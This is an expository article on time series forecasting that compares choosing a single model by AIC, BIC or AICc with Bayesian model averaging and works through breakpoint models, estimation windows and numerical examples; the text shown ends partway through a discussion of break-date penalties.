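# Choosing one time series model or averaging over several: AIC, BIC, breakpoints and Bayesian model averaging

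## What is uncertain when a time series is forecast?

A time series is a sequence of observations in order of time, such as a firm's monthly sales or a city's yearly mean temperature. Neighbouring observations usually depend on each other, and forecasters use that dependence to estimate future values with a model, a mathematical description of how the series behaves. Often several models fit the past about equally well but imply quite different futures. Forecasters commonly use the data to choose one model, then forecast as if they had known all along that it was the right one. Bayesian model averaging instead keeps several models and weights each one's forecast by the model's probability given the data. How much does choosing a single model worsen forecasts, and does averaging avoid that loss?

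### Structure and parameters

Most models split the value of a series at time t into a predictable part and an unpredictable one:

Xₜ = μₜ + εₜ

Engineers call μₜ the signal and εₜ the noise. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, recommends these terms because the "error" εₜ is not a mistake. The simplest signal is a constant level. A straight trend has the signal μₜ = a + bt, where b is the slope. In a first-order autoregressive model, the signal is a fixed multiple of the previous value. Forecasters usually assume the noise terms are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and constant variance σ². The horizon is the number of time steps between the last observation and the value to be forecast.

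In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, David Draper (1995) wrote a model as a pair, M = (S, θ). The structure S is the form of the model, such as a straight line rather than a curve, or normal noise rather than some other kind. The parameters θ are numbers, such as a slope, that have meaning only within a given structure. Lines that rise by 0.8 and 0.9 a month share a structure but differ in a parameter. A constant level is a different structure, and so is a breakpoint model, in which the slope changes at some date.

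The division between S and θ depends partly on how one writes the model. A constant level, for example, is also a line with a slope of exactly 0. Draper's example is Darwin's measurements of plant heights, which Ronald Fisher had analysed assuming normal errors. George Box and George Tiao later treated the normal distribution as one member of a wider family of symmetric distributions, and so replaced a structural assumption with a parameter for the distribution's shape. The division still matters in practice because forecasters routinely acknowledge uncertainty about whatever they include in θ, but much less often about S.

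### From likelihood to forecast

Suppose a firm's monthly orders over half a year are 98, 101, 100, 103, 101 and 103, and the noise has a known standard deviation of 2. Let x be all the observed data and y the future value. Suppose also that the structure S is a constant level, so θ is a single number.

The likelihood, p(x | θ, S), is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. For example, a reading of 103 is about four and a half times as probable if the level is 101 as if it is 99. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values that maximize the likelihood. Here the estimated level is 101, the average of the six readings.

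The likelihood alone gives no probabilities for θ. For those a forecaster needs a prior, p(θ | S), which states how plausible each parameter value was before the data came in. Someone who knows the firm only roughly might use a normal distribution centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each parameter value after the data:

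p(θ | x, S) = p(x | θ, S) p(θ | S) / p(x | S)

In the example, the posterior is centred very close to 101 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The six readings have narrowed the likely range from 80–120 to 99.4–102.6. The denominator, p(x | S), is the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

The predictive distribution gives the probabilities of all possible future values. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, obtain it by averaging the forecasts that go with each parameter value, using the posterior as the weight:

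p(y | x, S) = ∫ p(y | x, θ, S) p(θ | x, S) dθ

The resulting forecast for next month's orders is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.16, which gives a 95% interval from 96.8 to 105.2. Treating the maximum likelihood estimate of 101 as exact would give a slightly narrower interval, from 97.1 to 104.9. Both calculations assume that orders have a constant level.

### Noise, parameters, structure

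Writing about insurance in *Uncertainty in the Modelling Process*, the actuary Andrew Cairns (1995) gave three reasons why a quantity such as the future value of an investment is uncertain: the model itself contains randomness, the analyst has only estimates of the parameters, and the analyst had to choose the model. He added that insurers routinely assessed only the randomness within the model.

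Noise remains however much one learns about the rest. Parameter uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and for a constant level the arithmetic is simple enough to show it. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, work out the variance of the forecast when the noise variance is σ², the prior variance of the level is τ² and there are n observations:

Var(y | x) = σ² + 1 / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

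The second term comes from uncertainty about the parameter. It is 0.66 with the six months of orders, compared with 4 for the noise, and would be 0.07 with sixty months. Chatfield concludes that parameter uncertainty usually matters less than uncertainty about the model's structure. He makes an exception for series shorter than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many parameters and the horizon is long.

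Structural uncertainty, by contrast, is uncertainty about which form of model to use. The six readings drift upwards, and a straight line fitted to them rises by 0.8 a month. With each model at its best parameter values, the data are about four times as probable under the line as under a constant level, but the line has an extra parameter and so could not have fitted worse. Either model is reasonable. For next month the line forecasts 103.8 and the constant level 101, a gap not much wider than the noise. For a year ahead, the forecasts are 112.6 and 101.

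Suppose the forecaster starts with nearly flat priors on the parameters and, after seeing the data, gives each structure a probability of one half. The forecast variance then divides as follows.

| Source of variance | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Parameters | 2.1 | 24.7 |
| Structure | 2.0 | 33.6 |
| Total | 8.0 | 62.3 |

Noise makes up half the forecast variance one month ahead but only about 6% twelve months ahead, when disagreement between the two structures accounts for more than half. The part due to parameter uncertainty also grows, because a small error in a slope adds up each month. The exact figures depend on the even split between the structures and on the short series, but the same pattern over the horizon appears wherever the structures diverge.

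Behind the table is an identity that Dustin and Clarke derive by applying the law of total variance twice:

Var(y | x) = E_S E_θ[Var(y | x, θ, S)] + E_S Var_θ[E(y | x, θ, S)] + Var_S[E(y | x, S)]

Here E and Var are the mean and variance over the posterior probabilities of whatever the subscript names. The first term is the noise variance, averaged over parameters and structures. The second measures how much the expected value changes as the parameters vary within a structure. The third measures how much the forecasts differ between structures. It is zero only if one structure has all the probability or if every structure with any probability gives the same forecast. Dustin and Clarke also point out that conditioning in a different order splits the same total variance into different terms. The division into noise, parameters and structure is therefore a choice, though a natural one for a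 forecaster who settles on a structure before estimating anything.

Other lists of these uncertainties are longer. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) adds imprecise input data and the possibility that the relation between a series and its causes will drift. Chatfield likewise warns that a model may change during the forecast period, as happened with many economic series after the oil crisis of 1973. Such a change can be counted as uncertainty about structure, because assuming that the slope will stay the same is a structural assumption. But past data give little information about a break that has not yet happened, and this limits every method that weights structures by their fit to the past.

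Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, judged uncertainty about the form of the model likely to be more serious than the sources that statisticians had studied far more. Rob Hyndman's post *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014) describes a test of exponential smoothing models, which weight recent observations more heavily than old ones, on data held back from fitting. Their 95% intervals contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time. Hyndman blames missing sources of uncertainty in general, so the shortfall cannot all be attributed to the form of the model. More direct evidence comes from bagging, a method that forecasts many resampled copies of a series and combines the results. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's theory and practice, reports that Fotios Petropoulos and colleagues studied why bagging works by separating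 uncertainty about the form of the model, the data and the parameters. They found that dealing with the form of the model was enough to get the better performance.

A wrong structure can also go unnoticed for a long time. Draper describes how physicists published a succession of accepted values for the speed of light, each with an error band, and every 20 years or so a new value fell outside the earlier band. The standard structure treated each measurement as the true value plus random error and left out the bias of the particular experiment, so estimating the parameters more carefully could not have made the bands wide enough.

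### The single-best-model approach

Draper calls the usual practice the S*-approach, where S* is the chosen structure. The forecaster examines the data, searches among candidate structures and settles on one, often the one with the lowest AIC or BIC, two scores that reward fit and penalize extra parameters. The forecast then comes from the predictive distribution under S* alone. Draper grants that this correctly accounts for noise and parameter uncertainty, given S*. It leaves out uncertainty about the structure itself. Many forecasters also ignore parameter uncertainty by treating the estimates as exact.

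It is easy to see exactly what the practice assumes by writing down the forecast that omits nothing. With a finite list of structures S₁, S₂ and so on, the rules of probability give

p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(y | x, Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ | x)

where the weight on each structure is its posterior probability, proportional to its marginal likelihood times its prior probability:

p(Sᵢ | x) ∝ p(x | Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ)

If S* has a prior probability of 1 and every other structure has a prior probability of 0, the product on the right is 0 for all the others, whatever the data. The posterior probability of S* is therefore 1, and the forecast is p(y | x, S*), which is also the forecast from choosing S* and ignoring the alternatives. Choosing one structure is thus a special case of averaging, and it sets the term for structure in the variance identity to zero.

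No evidence could correct a prior that gives S* probability 1. Draper cites what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that a possibility with prior probability 0 also has posterior probability 0. The forecaster also set this prior after looking at the data, and would have given S* a probability well below 1 before looking. Chatfield calls the procedure illogical, since anyone who searches a wide class of models for the best fit has admitted to not knowing the true one.

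A forecaster who chooses the constant level reports a 95% interval of 96.8 to 105.2 for the firm's orders a year ahead, while one who chooses the line reports 98.4 to 126.8. Under the constant-level model, the line's central forecast of 112.6 is more than five standard deviations from the mean. The forecaster who chose the level therefore treats an outcome as practically impossible even though it looked quite likely before the choice.

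Despite much criticism, analysts still select a model and then treat it as the one they had in mind from the start. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues described this as standard statistical practice and said it leads people to make riskier decisions than they realize. *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (2025), which concerns a United Nations indicator of schoolchildren's reading and mathematics, makes the same complaint about how analysts use projection models.

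One defence of choosing a single model is that nobody can weigh every structure. Draper illustrates this with a series of only ten yes-or-no outcomes, which has 1,024 possible sequences. A model assigns a probability to each sequence, which takes 1,023 numbers to specify. Assuming independent outcomes with a common probability cuts this to one number. Each further observation doubles the number of sequences, while the information that could distinguish one structure from another builds up far more slowly. Every forecaster must therefore give probability 0 to nearly all conceivable structures, and someone who averages only considers more of them than someone who chooses. Forecasts from a longer list of models can also be badly wrong. In 1980, forecasts of the 1986 oil price from ten leading econometric models averaged about three times the actual price.

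## What do AIC and BIC measure?

A forecaster who wants to settle on one structure cannot simply take the one that fits best, because an extra parameter never makes the best fit worse. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, pointed out that maximum likelihood therefore always leads to the largest model on offer. His criterion, BIC, and the slightly older AIC of Hirotugu Akaike both add a charge for each parameter:

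AIC = −2 ln p(x | θ̂, S) + 2k

BIC = −2 ln p(x | θ̂, S) + k ln n

Here θ̂ stands for the maximum likelihood estimates, n for the number of observations and k for the number of estimated parameters, including the noise variance if the forecaster estimates it. The forecaster chooses the structure with the lowest score. For the firm's six monthly orders, with a known noise standard deviation of 2, the line has one more parameter than the constant level and raises twice the log-likelihood by 2.8. Since ln 6 is about 1.8, the line's AIC is lower by 0.8 and its BIC by 1.0.

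The formulas differ only in the price of a parameter, but they estimate different quantities.

### AIC: fit to new data

AIC rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when one probability distribution stands in for another. If f is the process that produced the data and g is a model, the divergence is

I(f, g) = ∫ f(x) ln [f(x) / g(x)] dx = E_f[ln f(x)] − E_f[ln g(x)]

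The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution f and a model g is zero only if the two are identical. Nobody knows f, but the term E_f[ln f(x)] is the same for every model, so the ranking depends only on E_f[ln g(x)], the average log-likelihood that the model gives to new data from the same process. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, stress that this argument does not require the true model to be among the candidates, only that some candidates are closer to f than others.

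The forecaster has only the sample used to estimate the parameters, and a model fits that sample better, on average, than it would fit new data. Suppose orders have a constant level and known noise variance σ². The squared deviations of n readings from their own average have an expected sum of (n − 1)σ², because that average partly follows the noise in those readings. The squared deviations of n new readings from the old average have an expected sum of (n + 1)σ², because each new reading has its own noise and the old average is slightly off. The log-likelihood falls by 1 for every 2σ² in this sum, so its expected value is exactly 1 higher on the old data than on new data. With six readings and a variance of 4, the two expected sums are 20 and 28.

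A second parameter, such as a slope, adds another 1 to the overstatement. Akaike found that, for a wide range of models, the maximised log-likelihood in large samples exceeds its expected value on new data by about k. AIC corrects for this by subtracting k, then multiplies the result by −2 for historical reasons.

The correction of k is accurate only when the model is reasonably close to f. Kei Takeuchi derived a more general version in 1976 that does not need this condition, but it requires estimating two k-by-k matrices and is reliable only in large samples. Ding, Tarokh and Yang report in *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) that analysts rarely use it.

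Small samples cause a more common problem. A model with many parameters relative to the data leaves residuals that are too small, so the forecaster underestimates the noise variance and the model looks better than it is. For linear models with normal noise, the corrected criterion is

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

The extra term shrinks to zero as n grows and becomes very large as k approaches n. For the six orders, if the forecaster has to estimate the noise variance, the constant level has two parameters and the line has three. The line's AIC is then 3.8 lower. AICc adds 4 to the score of the constant level and 12 to that of the line, so the constant level's AICc is 4.2 lower. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 observations per parameter in the largest model. By that rule, if the line is the largest model, a forecaster needs about ten years of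 monthly data to use plain AIC. Burnham and Anderson blame much of AIC's reputation for overfitting on analysts who left out the correction.

AIC and AICc have a further problem with trends, which a larger sample does not remove. *Correcting the corrected AIC* points out that the derivation of AICc assumes the new data have the same predictor values as the old. In a trend model the predictor is time, so the "new data" are a second draw from the same six months, not data from later months. Over those six months, the error in the fitted line has an average variance of 1.3. A year after the last observation, the variance is 48.7. The AIC and AICc penalties account only for the 1.3, so they are poor guides to how well a fitted slope will forecast far ahead.

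### BIC: probability of the data

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, p(x | S). The marginal likelihood already penalizes complexity because a flexible model spreads its prior over many parameter values, most of which fit the data badly.

Averaging the likelihood over the prior usually has no exact formula. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the log-likelihood near its peak with a parabola. With one parameter this is

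ln p(x | θ, S) ≈ ln p(x | θ̂, S) − nJ(θ − θ̂)² / 2

where J is the curvature that one observation contributes on average. The likelihood is then a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a large sample the prior is nearly flat across so narrow a curve, so the average is the height of the peak times the prior density there times the area of a bell curve of height 1:

p(x | S) ≈ p(x | θ̂, S) · p(θ̂ | S) · √(2π / nJ)

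With k parameters, the factor 1/√n appears k times. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives −2 ln p(x | θ̂, S) + k ln n, plus terms that do not grow with n. BIC drops those terms, including the one that contains the prior.

In small samples, the terms BIC drops can be larger than the ones it keeps. If the prior standard deviation for the firm's level of orders is 10, the exact penalty for that parameter is 5.0 after six months and 7.3 after sixty, whereas BIC's penalty is 1.8 and 4.1. The shortfall is 3.2 in both cases, and it never disappears, though it matters less as the evidence grows. BIC would be nearly exact for a prior with a standard deviation of about 2, which carries as much information as one month's orders.

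Schwarz proved his result for independent observations and a family of models that includes linear regression with normal noise. Time series break the independence assumption, although Ding and colleagues report that BIC's main guarantee also holds when analysts choose how many past values to include in an autoregression. AIC and BIC also assume that the likelihood has a smooth peak, which it does not have when analysts find a breakpoint by searching over dates.

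### Why one charge grows and the other does not

The marginal likelihood can also be written as a product of forecasts:

p(x | S) = p(x₁ | S) · p(x₂ | x₁, S) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, S) · …

Each factor in the marginal likelihood is the probability that the model gave to the next observation, using only the earlier ones. After t readings, the estimate of a constant level has an error variance of σ²/t, which lowers the expected log-likelihood of the next reading by about 1/(2t). Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is roughly ln n, the total loss is about half of ln n per parameter, and doubling it gives BIC's penalty. BIC therefore includes the estimation error in every forecast the model would have made since the series began, even the early ones based on hardly any data. AIC includes only the estimation error that remains after all n observations. The loss from that error is smaller for each new reading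 as n grows, but AIC adds it up over n new readings, so the total stays constant.

The same difference between AIC and BIC appears in two methods that take more computation. According to Ding and colleagues, AIC is equivalent in large samples to leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the analyst predicts each observation from all the others. BIC is close to a method that adds up the squared errors of successive one-step forecasts.

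The effect of the different penalties in AIC and BIC is easy to compute for a single extra slope with normal noise of known variance. The forecaster should leave the slope out if its true value is zero, but including it improves the fit to new data if its true value is twice its standard error. The table gives the chance of making the wrong choice in each case.

| Observations | BIC's charge | Adds a useless slope: AIC | Adds a useless slope: BIC | Omits a useful slope: AIC | Omits a useful slope: BIC |
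|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 16% | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.1 | 16% | 4% | 28% | 51% |
| 500 | 6.2 | 16% | 1% | 28% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 8.5 | 16% | 0.4% | 28% | 82% |

Schwarz noted that BIC penalizes each extra parameter more heavily than AIC does once a series has at least eight observations. With AIC, the chance of adding a slope whose true value is zero stays at 16% however long the series becomes.

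### Finding the true structure and forecasting well

A criterion is consistent if the probability of choosing the best structure approaches 1 as data accumulate. BIC is consistent when the true structure is among the candidates. If the data come from a second-order autoregression, BIC will eventually reject the first-order model because it fits too badly, and the third-order model because its extra parameter improves the fit by less than the penalty for adding it. AIC will also eventually reject the first-order model, but even in large samples it will sometimes choose a model with too many parameters.

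BIC can be consistent even when none of the candidates is the true model. Burnham and Anderson show that it then settles on the quasi-true model, the smallest of the candidates closest to f. A posterior probability near 1 is therefore no evidence that a structure is true, since it may only be the best of a poor set.

AIC has a different advantage, called asymptotic efficiency. When every candidate is an approximation and larger models keep getting closer to the truth, the model with the lowest AIC forecasts almost as well as the best candidate, and the gap vanishes in large samples. Burnham and Anderson think this describes most real data, in which a few effects are large and many others taper off towards zero. A series whose growth rate drifts gradually is one example, because lines with more breakpoints approximate it more closely but none is exactly right. The best model then depends on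 the sample size, since a longer series can support more breakpoints.

Ding and colleagues tested both claims by simulating series of 500 observations and choosing among autoregressions of order 1 to 15. A model's avoidable error is the part of its forecast error that exceeds the noise variance. They measured efficiency as the smallest avoidable error among the candidates divided by that of the chosen model, so a perfect score is 1. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

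| Process that produced the data | Efficiency: AIC | Efficiency: BIC | Average order chosen: AIC | Average order chosen: BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression of order 3 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| Moving average (no candidate is exact) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 9.34 | 5.39 |
| Autoregression of order 10 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6.99 | 4.02 |

The last row is a reason for caution about the usual advice to use BIC if the true model is among the candidates. The true model was a candidate there, but 500 observations were too few to estimate ten coefficients well, and a smaller, false model forecast better. The true order became the best choice only at about 2,000 observations. *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) is the standard reference on the conflict between the two criteria. In separate work on regressions with a single slope, Yang called the usual advice "far from being accurate".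 *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which BIC almost surely selects the smaller one in large samples, although the larger one predicts better.

These efficiencies make the choice look more important than it is for short-term forecasts. Estimating ten coefficients from 500 observations adds only about 2% to the variance of a one-step forecast, so a choice that doubles the avoidable error may barely change the total error. The choice matters much more when forecasting a trend far ahead, because estimation error can then be many times larger than the noise.

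### Yang's result

In regression, AIC is minimax-rate optimal, which means that its largest possible error, over all the truths that might hold, shrinks as fast as any method's could as the sample grows. Yang (2005) proved that no consistent criterion has this property in regression, so none can forecast as well as AIC in the worst case.

The slope example shows why. Leaving out a slope that is z standard errors from zero adds z² units of squared error, while estimating it adds 1 unit. Under BIC, the forecaster omits slopes up to about √(ln n) standard errors from zero, so the worst-case error is about ln n units, which grows without limit. AIC's cutoff stays at 1.4 standard errors, so its worst-case error stays bounded. A higher fixed cutoff would not make AIC consistent, because a useless slope would still pass it some fixed fraction of the time. That fraction falls to zero only if the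 cutoff keeps rising, which also keeps increasing the worst-case error. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (2014) describes the same conflict, noting that a method keeps its worst-case error low by choosing the complex model with high probability, including when the simple one is true.

*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar result for choosing the number of components in a mixture of distributions. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) reports that the same failure occurs in Bayesian model averaging when the analyst specifies the priors subjectively.

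One criterion can achieve the weaker goal of being both consistent and efficient when the truth stays fixed as n grows. Yang's argument relies on a true slope that takes a different, awkward size at each sample size, whereas any fixed nonzero slope, however small, will eventually exceed BIC's cutoff because its standard error keeps shrinking. Ding and colleagues describe the Bridge criterion, which imposes a heavy penalty on small models and a lighter one on each further parameter, and excludes models larger than the one AIC would select. In their simulations its efficiency was 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67, close to the better of AIC and BIC each time. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) instead uses a probability distribution that allows the best model to change as data accumulate. In some settings, selecting a model with this distribution is consistent, while averaging with it achieves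 the minimax rate, so the forecaster uses one model to explain the series and a mixture to predict it.

### What a gap in score means

A single AIC or BIC score has no meaning, because it contains constants that depend on the data and the sample size. Burnham and Anderson have seen AIC values from −600 to 340,000. Only differences in score between models fitted to the same data matter, and a difference of 10 is as important between 280,000 and 280,010 as between 20 and 30.

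Since both scores are −2 times a logarithm, a gap of Δ corresponds to a ratio of exp(Δ/2).

| Gap | Ratio in favour of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 7 | 33 to 1 |
| 10 | 148 to 1 |

For BIC, this is roughly the ratio of the marginal likelihoods, which is also the ratio of the posterior probabilities if the forecaster thought both structures equally likely beforehand. For AIC, it is a looser measure of which model is closest to f. Burnham and Anderson show that it becomes a ratio of posterior probabilities only under a particular prior that depends on the sample size and the number of parameters.

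With two candidates, a gap of 2 gives the model with the higher score a probability of about 27%, which is weak grounds for discarding it. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a model within 2 of the best has substantial support, one that trails by 4 to 7 has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. The firm's AIC gap of 0.8 gives odds of only 1.5 to 1 for the line, yet the two models' forecasts for a year ahead differ by 11.6.

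AIC can never strongly favour a simple model over one that contains it as a special case and has one more parameter. The larger model fits at least as well and its penalty is 2 higher, so its AIC can be at most 2 higher. The odds in favour of a constant level over a line therefore never exceed 2.7 to 1, even if the data are perfectly flat. With BIC the limit is √n to 1, or about 7.7 to 1 after sixty months.

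Analysts who agree on the data and the candidate models can still select different models. *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection* describes such a dispute among researchers who study how fossil traits, such as the width of a tooth, changed over geological time. They classify each series of measurements as stasis, a directional trend or a random walk. Gene Hunt chose the model that did best on a version of AIC, while Melanie Hopkins and Scott Lidgard also required it to beat the runner-up by a clear margin. Other researchers use hypothesis tests, and the methods sometimes classify the same series differently. The paper argues that the choice of method depends partly on whether a researcher believes the true process is among the candidates, a question the data often cannot settle.

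### The case for choosing one model

Selecting one model still has advantages. The firm's managers can understand "orders are rising by 0.8 a month", argue about it and compare it with what they know of their customers. An analyst can inspect the residuals of one model and see where it fails, as Kjetil Voje did for the fossil series by testing whether the selected model's assumptions fitted the data. Another analyst can reuse a straight-line model by copying its intercept, slope and noise variance. A mixture of forty structures is harder to explain, and a fault in one of them is harder to notice.

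The scores are also easy to compute, because any program that fits a model by maximum likelihood reports the likelihood value they use. Neither score requires the forecaster to state a prior, so two people with the same data, candidate models and criterion will get the same ranking.

Some purposes call for a single answer. Ding and colleagues give the example of medical researchers deciding which genes to follow up in costly experiments, who benefit from BIC's protection against spurious findings. They add that a model chosen for prediction may have beaten close competitors by luck and still forecast nearly as well as any of them. Such a model should not be read as an explanation of the series. When one structure leads by 20 points, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1, so averaging over the same candidates would hardly change the forecast.

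AIC and BIC rank fitted models, but once the forecaster has chosen one, its score plays no part in calculating the width of the forecast interval. Leo Breiman called the habit of computing precision this way, as if the model had not been chosen from several, a "quiet scandal". The line's interval for the firm's orders a year ahead would be the same if the line had won by 80 points instead of 0.8.

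## How does a breakpoint model differ from a straight line?

A straight line has one slope for the whole series, and its forecast extends that slope. A breakpoint model lets one or more parameters change at some date τ, and its forecast uses their values after the last change. Choosing between the two with a score such as AIC or BIC is difficult because the break date does not behave like an ordinary parameter.

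### Four structures

The straight line is

Xₜ = a + bt + εₜ

A straight line suits a series whose causes acted with the same strength throughout, such as the sales of a firm that gains customers at a steady rate.

A joined trend changes slope at τ without changing level there:

Xₜ = a + bt + d · max(0, t − τ) + εₜ

The extra term is zero up to τ and then grows by d a year, so the slope changes from b to b + d and the graph has a kink. This suits a cause that changes the growth rate but cannot shift the level suddenly. Aghaei, Phillips and Kantz (2025), in *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series*, used this model for local temperatures because the processes that heat the planet change continuously. They also chose it because, when they fitted two unjoined lines to simulated data with a single upward trend, about 20% of the fits had at least one falling slope, offset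 by a large upward jump.

A trend with a jump has separate lines for the two regimes:

Xₜ = a₁ + b₁t + εₜ for t ≤ τ
Xₜ = a₂ + b₂t + εₜ for t > τ

In a breakpoint model, something shifted the series suddenly, such as a merger, a new tax or a new measuring instrument. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*, give the example of American weather stations, which typically replace their gauges every 25 years or so. The recorded values can then shift even though the weather has not changed.

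In an autoregression, the change may be in how the series responds to its own past:

Xₜ = c₁ + φ₁Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ for t ≤ τ
Xₜ = c₂ + φ₂Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ for t > τ

The coefficient φ determines how long a shock lasts. When φ is 0.9, 59% of a shock remains after five steps, and when it is 0.7, only 17% does. A break in φ might follow a change in how quickly a central bank reacts to inflation. The long-run mean of the series is c/(1 − φ), so a break in φ also shifts the mean unless c changes to compensate.

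Wang and Zivot, in *A Time Series Model of Multiple Structural Changes*, combine several kinds of break in one equation:

Xₜ = aₜ + bₜt + φ₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + φᵣXₜ₋ᵣ + sₜuₜ

The level term aₜ, the trend term bₜ and the noise size sₜ are constant within a regime and can change at each break. The φ coefficients stay the same throughout, and uₜ is standard normal noise. Because the equation includes past values, the series responds gradually to a break in aₜ. With a single φ of 0.5, it covers half the distance to its new level in the first step and three quarters by the second.

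The type of break determines how the forecasts differ. Forecasts from a straight line and a line with a kink move apart by a fixed amount each year. A jump that doesn't change the slope shifts every later forecast by the same amount. After a break in an autoregression with φ below 1, the forecast approaches the new long-run mean, so the gap between the old and new models eventually stops growing.

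### An eleven-year series

Suppose a series has these yearly values:

5.6, 7.3, 7.9, 7.9, 9.3, 9.4, 11.9, 12.5, 13.3, 15.3, 15.6

The table gives the best fit of each trend structure. The residual sum of squares (RSS) is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the fitted values, so a smaller RSS means a closer fit. For the kink and the jump, the forecaster tried every year as the break date and kept the best.

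| Structure | Slope | RSS | Forecast, year 12 | Forecast, year 16 | Forecast, year 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 | 3.247 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 35.5 |
| Kink at year 6 | 0.8, then 1.2 | 2.120 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 40.0 |
| Jump after year 6 | 0.71, then 1.02 | 1.535 | 16.8 | 20.9 | 36.2 |

The noise around these fits has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 or 0.6. The forecasts from the line and the kink model differ by about one standard deviation next year and by more than seven in twenty years. The kink's date is also uncertain. A model with the kink at year 5 has an RSS of 2.229, almost as low as with the kink at year 6, and its forecast for year 16 is 21.6.

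Much of the disagreement comes from one reading, the low value of 9.4 in year 6. A line fitted to years 6 to 11 has a slope of 1.2 and forecasts 22.0 for year 16, the same as the kink model. Without year 6, the slope falls to 1.02 and the forecast to 20.9. Growth has accelerated by half if 9.4 is the start of a faster trend, but if it is the last year of a slower one, growth since the break has been almost the same as the average over the whole series.

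### How much old data to use

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that even when a forecaster is sure that a break happened, keeping some of the data from before it often reduces the mean squared forecast error. The older data bias the estimates towards values that no longer hold, but the extra observations reduce the variance of the estimates.

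The trade-off is easiest to see for a constant level that shifts once. Let the shift be δ noise standard deviations, with v₁ readings from before the break and v₂ from after it. If the forecaster averages all of them, the expected squared error of the next forecast, divided by the noise variance, is

1 + δ² (v₁ / (v₁ + v₂))² + 1 / (v₁ + v₂)

The 1 is the unavoidable noise, the middle term is the squared bias, and the last term is the estimation variance. Each old reading increases the squared bias and decreases the estimation variance. The table shows the error beyond the noise, as a percentage of the noise variance, for 40 readings before the break and 10 after it.

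| Size of shift (noise standard deviations) | New readings only | Best number of old readings | Error with that number | All 50 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 40 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 13 | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3 | 9.0% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1 | 9.9% | 66% |

If the shift is smaller than 1/√(2v₂), which is 0.22 here, the forecaster should ignore the break and use every old reading, even if they know the level has changed. Pesaran and Timmermann found that in their regression models it is best to use a larger share of the old data when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise increases at the break, which makes the old data more precise than the new.

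In the eleven-year series, fitting one slope to all the years adds 1.0 times the noise variance to the squared error of the forecast for year 16. Estimating a second slope raises this to 2.9 times, even if the date of the kink is known. A straight line would forecast year 16 better if the true change in slope were less than about 0.2 a year. The estimated change is 0.4 a year, with a standard error of about 0.2.

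In practice nobody knows the size of the break, and often nobody knows its date. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 to 200 observations and compared several ways of choosing which data to use. One method estimated the date and used only the data after it. Cross-validation tried many starting points and kept the one that best forecast the last quarter of the observations. Pooling averaged the forecasts from all the starting points.

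When there was no break, the full series forecast best, and the other methods that did not use an estimated break date were only 2% or 3% worse. When an autoregressive coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the full series forecast worst, while cross-validation and pooling did nearly as well as methods given the true date. Estimating the date first helped only when the break was large. With a small break at observation 25 of 100, the average estimated date was 16, so the chosen windows included too much old data. When only the noise variance changed, the full series usually forecast best.

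Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest that a window contain at least two or three times as many observations as there are unknown parameters. A line with unknown noise has three parameters (the intercept, the slope and the noise variance), so the suggested minimum is six observations, even using the lower multiple. The windows of five and six years that gave 20.9 and 22.0 are at or below that minimum.

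### What a break date costs

To score the line against the kink, the forecaster needs only their RSS values. With normal noise of unknown variance, −2 times the maximised log-likelihood equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant. The kink therefore improves the fit term by

11 · ln(3.247 / 2.120) = 4.69

The penalty for this improvement depends on how the forecaster chose the date. If the forecaster fixed it in advance, perhaps because a new law took effect in year 6, the kink adds one parameter, the change in slope. If the forecaster searched the data for the date, the date counts as a second extra parameter. The penalty for each extra parameter is 2 under AIC and ln 11, or 2.40, under BIC.

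| Date of the kink | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance (one extra parameter) | Kink by 2.7 | Kink by 2.3 | Line by 0.5 |
| Searched for (two extra parameters) | Kink by 0.7 | Line by 0.1 | Line by 7.9 |

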